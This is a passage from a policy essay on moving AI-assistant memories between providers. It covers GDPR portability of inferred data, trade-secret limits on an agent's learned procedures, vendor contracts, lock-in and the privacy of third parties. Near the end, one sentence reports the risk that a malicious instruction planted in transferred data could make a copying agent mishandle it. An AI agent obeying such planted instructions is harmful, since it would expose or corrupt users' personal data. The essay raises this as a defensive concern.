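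*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) points out that a portability request does not automatically trigger erasure. Someone who switches assistants therefore has a copy of their data with each provider until they separately request erasure under Article 17.

The main dispute is over the word "provided". *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) uses the example of Sofia, who is leaving a fitness app. She typed in her weight and meals. The app recorded her heart rate and running routes from her watch and calculated a score for how ready she was to train. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 count both the typed and the recorded data as provided by the user, but not what a company infers from them. On that reading, Sofia can take her heart rate data but not the score.

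Excluding inferred data from the right to portability leaves out much of what makes it hard to switch AI assistants. Ada can easily retype her preference for one-page forecasts, but not the picture of her work that the assistant has formed over two years. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* proposes that portability should include personal data used to customize a service, but not model weights or training data. The argument for the narrower reading is that Article 20 refers to what the person provided, and that inferences reflect the company's own methods and investment. The separate right of access still covers inferred data, so a user can demand to see the assistant's guesses, but can't insist on having them in a form that another assistant can load.

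California goes further on disclosure. Its privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose these inferences on request but need not reveal trade secrets. Utah's Digital Choice Act requires social media services to make user data portable, and DTI expects pressure for similar rules on AI.

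Under either reading of Article 20, the provider has to know which memories are inferences. If the store never recorded whether Ada said she was leaving or the assistant guessed it, the provider can't apply the distinction. Article 20 offers less to Vale, because the firm probably keeps its note on the basis of its legitimate interest in avoiding bad debts rather than consent or a contract, and because Vale didn't provide the note.

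### Who keeps what an agent learned

Portability rights concern personal data, but much of what agents learn at work isn't about anyone. The finance agent may have written a procedure for building forecasts or a lesson about checking for disputes. Provenance can show which agent wrote such a memory and for whom. *Beyond Provenance* (Lin, 2026) emphasizes that this doesn't settle who holds rights over the memory. Those rights depend on contracts, duties of confidentiality, copyright and trade secret law.

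Under the EU's 2016 directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law applies a similar test. The directive does not limit employees' use of experience and skills they honestly acquired in their normal work.

Suppose Ada leaves for a competitor. She has learned to check for open disputes before calling a customer a late payer, and she may use that lesson anywhere. But the agent's forecasting procedure is a file containing the firm's credit thresholds and code, so if she copies it, she is taking a company document, however much of it the agent learned by working with her. Courts have not settled how to treat procedures that an agent developed from one employee's habits. A reasonable contract would let Ada take her own preferences on tone and layout, but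 not the rest of the agent's memory.

*What should survive when you change AI tools* (2026) lists five things that should carry over: the state of the project, reusable methods, rules on authority, coordination and evidence. When an employee leaves, four of these clearly belong with the firm's work, and only the reusable methods are worth negotiating about.

With clients, confidentiality matters more than authorship. Suppose the firm hires an accounting company whose agents study the firm's invoices for a year. When the contract ends, the accountants should return or delete the facts about the firm and its customers, but they will want to keep their agents' lessons. The experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that they lose little by keeping only the general lessons. But even a general lesson can identify its source. "Glass importers dispute a third of their January invoices" identifies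 the client if the accountants have only one glass importer. The contract should specify in advance whether the accountants may keep lessons, and who checks them.

When the firm leaves its memory vendor, the GDPR requires the vendor, as a processor, to delete or return the personal data, whichever the firm chooses. That duty doesn't cover lessons about software or forecasting. The EU's Data Act may cover them, since it requires cloud providers to let customers switch and export their data, including data that the customer and the service generated together, but not the provider's own trade secrets. A vendor might argue that the scores its system uses to rank memories are trade secrets, so the firm should settle that point before it signs.

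The firm can also lose protection if employees routinely paste customer notes and procedures into personal assistants, because it will be harder to show that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Ada's import of the sentence about Vale into a private account could also be a data breach that the firm has to investigate.

### How freely memories should move

The argument for portability is strongest for a person's own preferences and history. DTI describes the risk that someone who has spent years adjusting an assistant can't leave it without starting again, which lets the provider raise prices or lower quality. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) propose a common way for applications to read and write memory through the Model Context Protocol. They also suggest penalizing vendors that lock in their users' context if independent memory services don't become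 established. This would include treating the forced use of a vendor's own memory store as illegal tying, which means making customers take one product to get another.

In Lin's economic model, portability and competition give more services access to memories now but shrink the stock of memories in the long run. Nobody has measured this effect in practice. Lin also finds that full ownership by either the platform or the person does worse than shared rights that the parties renew over time.

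Security is a more immediate reason for limits. An export gathers years of remarks into one file, so anyone who obtains it learns more than they would from any one conversation. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) calls trust a bigger barrier to portability than data formats and runs a registry that vets companies before they receive direct transfers. In posts collected with its *Portability in practice* (2026), DTI also considers having an AI agent copy data between two services. This would save the user work, but it might give the agent's provider access to the data, and a malicious instruction in the data could make the agent mishandle it.

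Vetting the recipient doesn't help the people whose details are in someone else's history. Vale can't object to a transfer that only Ada knows about. Under Article 20, portability must not harm the rights of others, but neither import prompt includes an instruction to leave other people out. Google's even has a category for the user's relationships. Anthropic tells users they can edit its prompt to exclude sensitive information. A better default would be to move what users said about themselves and ask before including anything about someone else.
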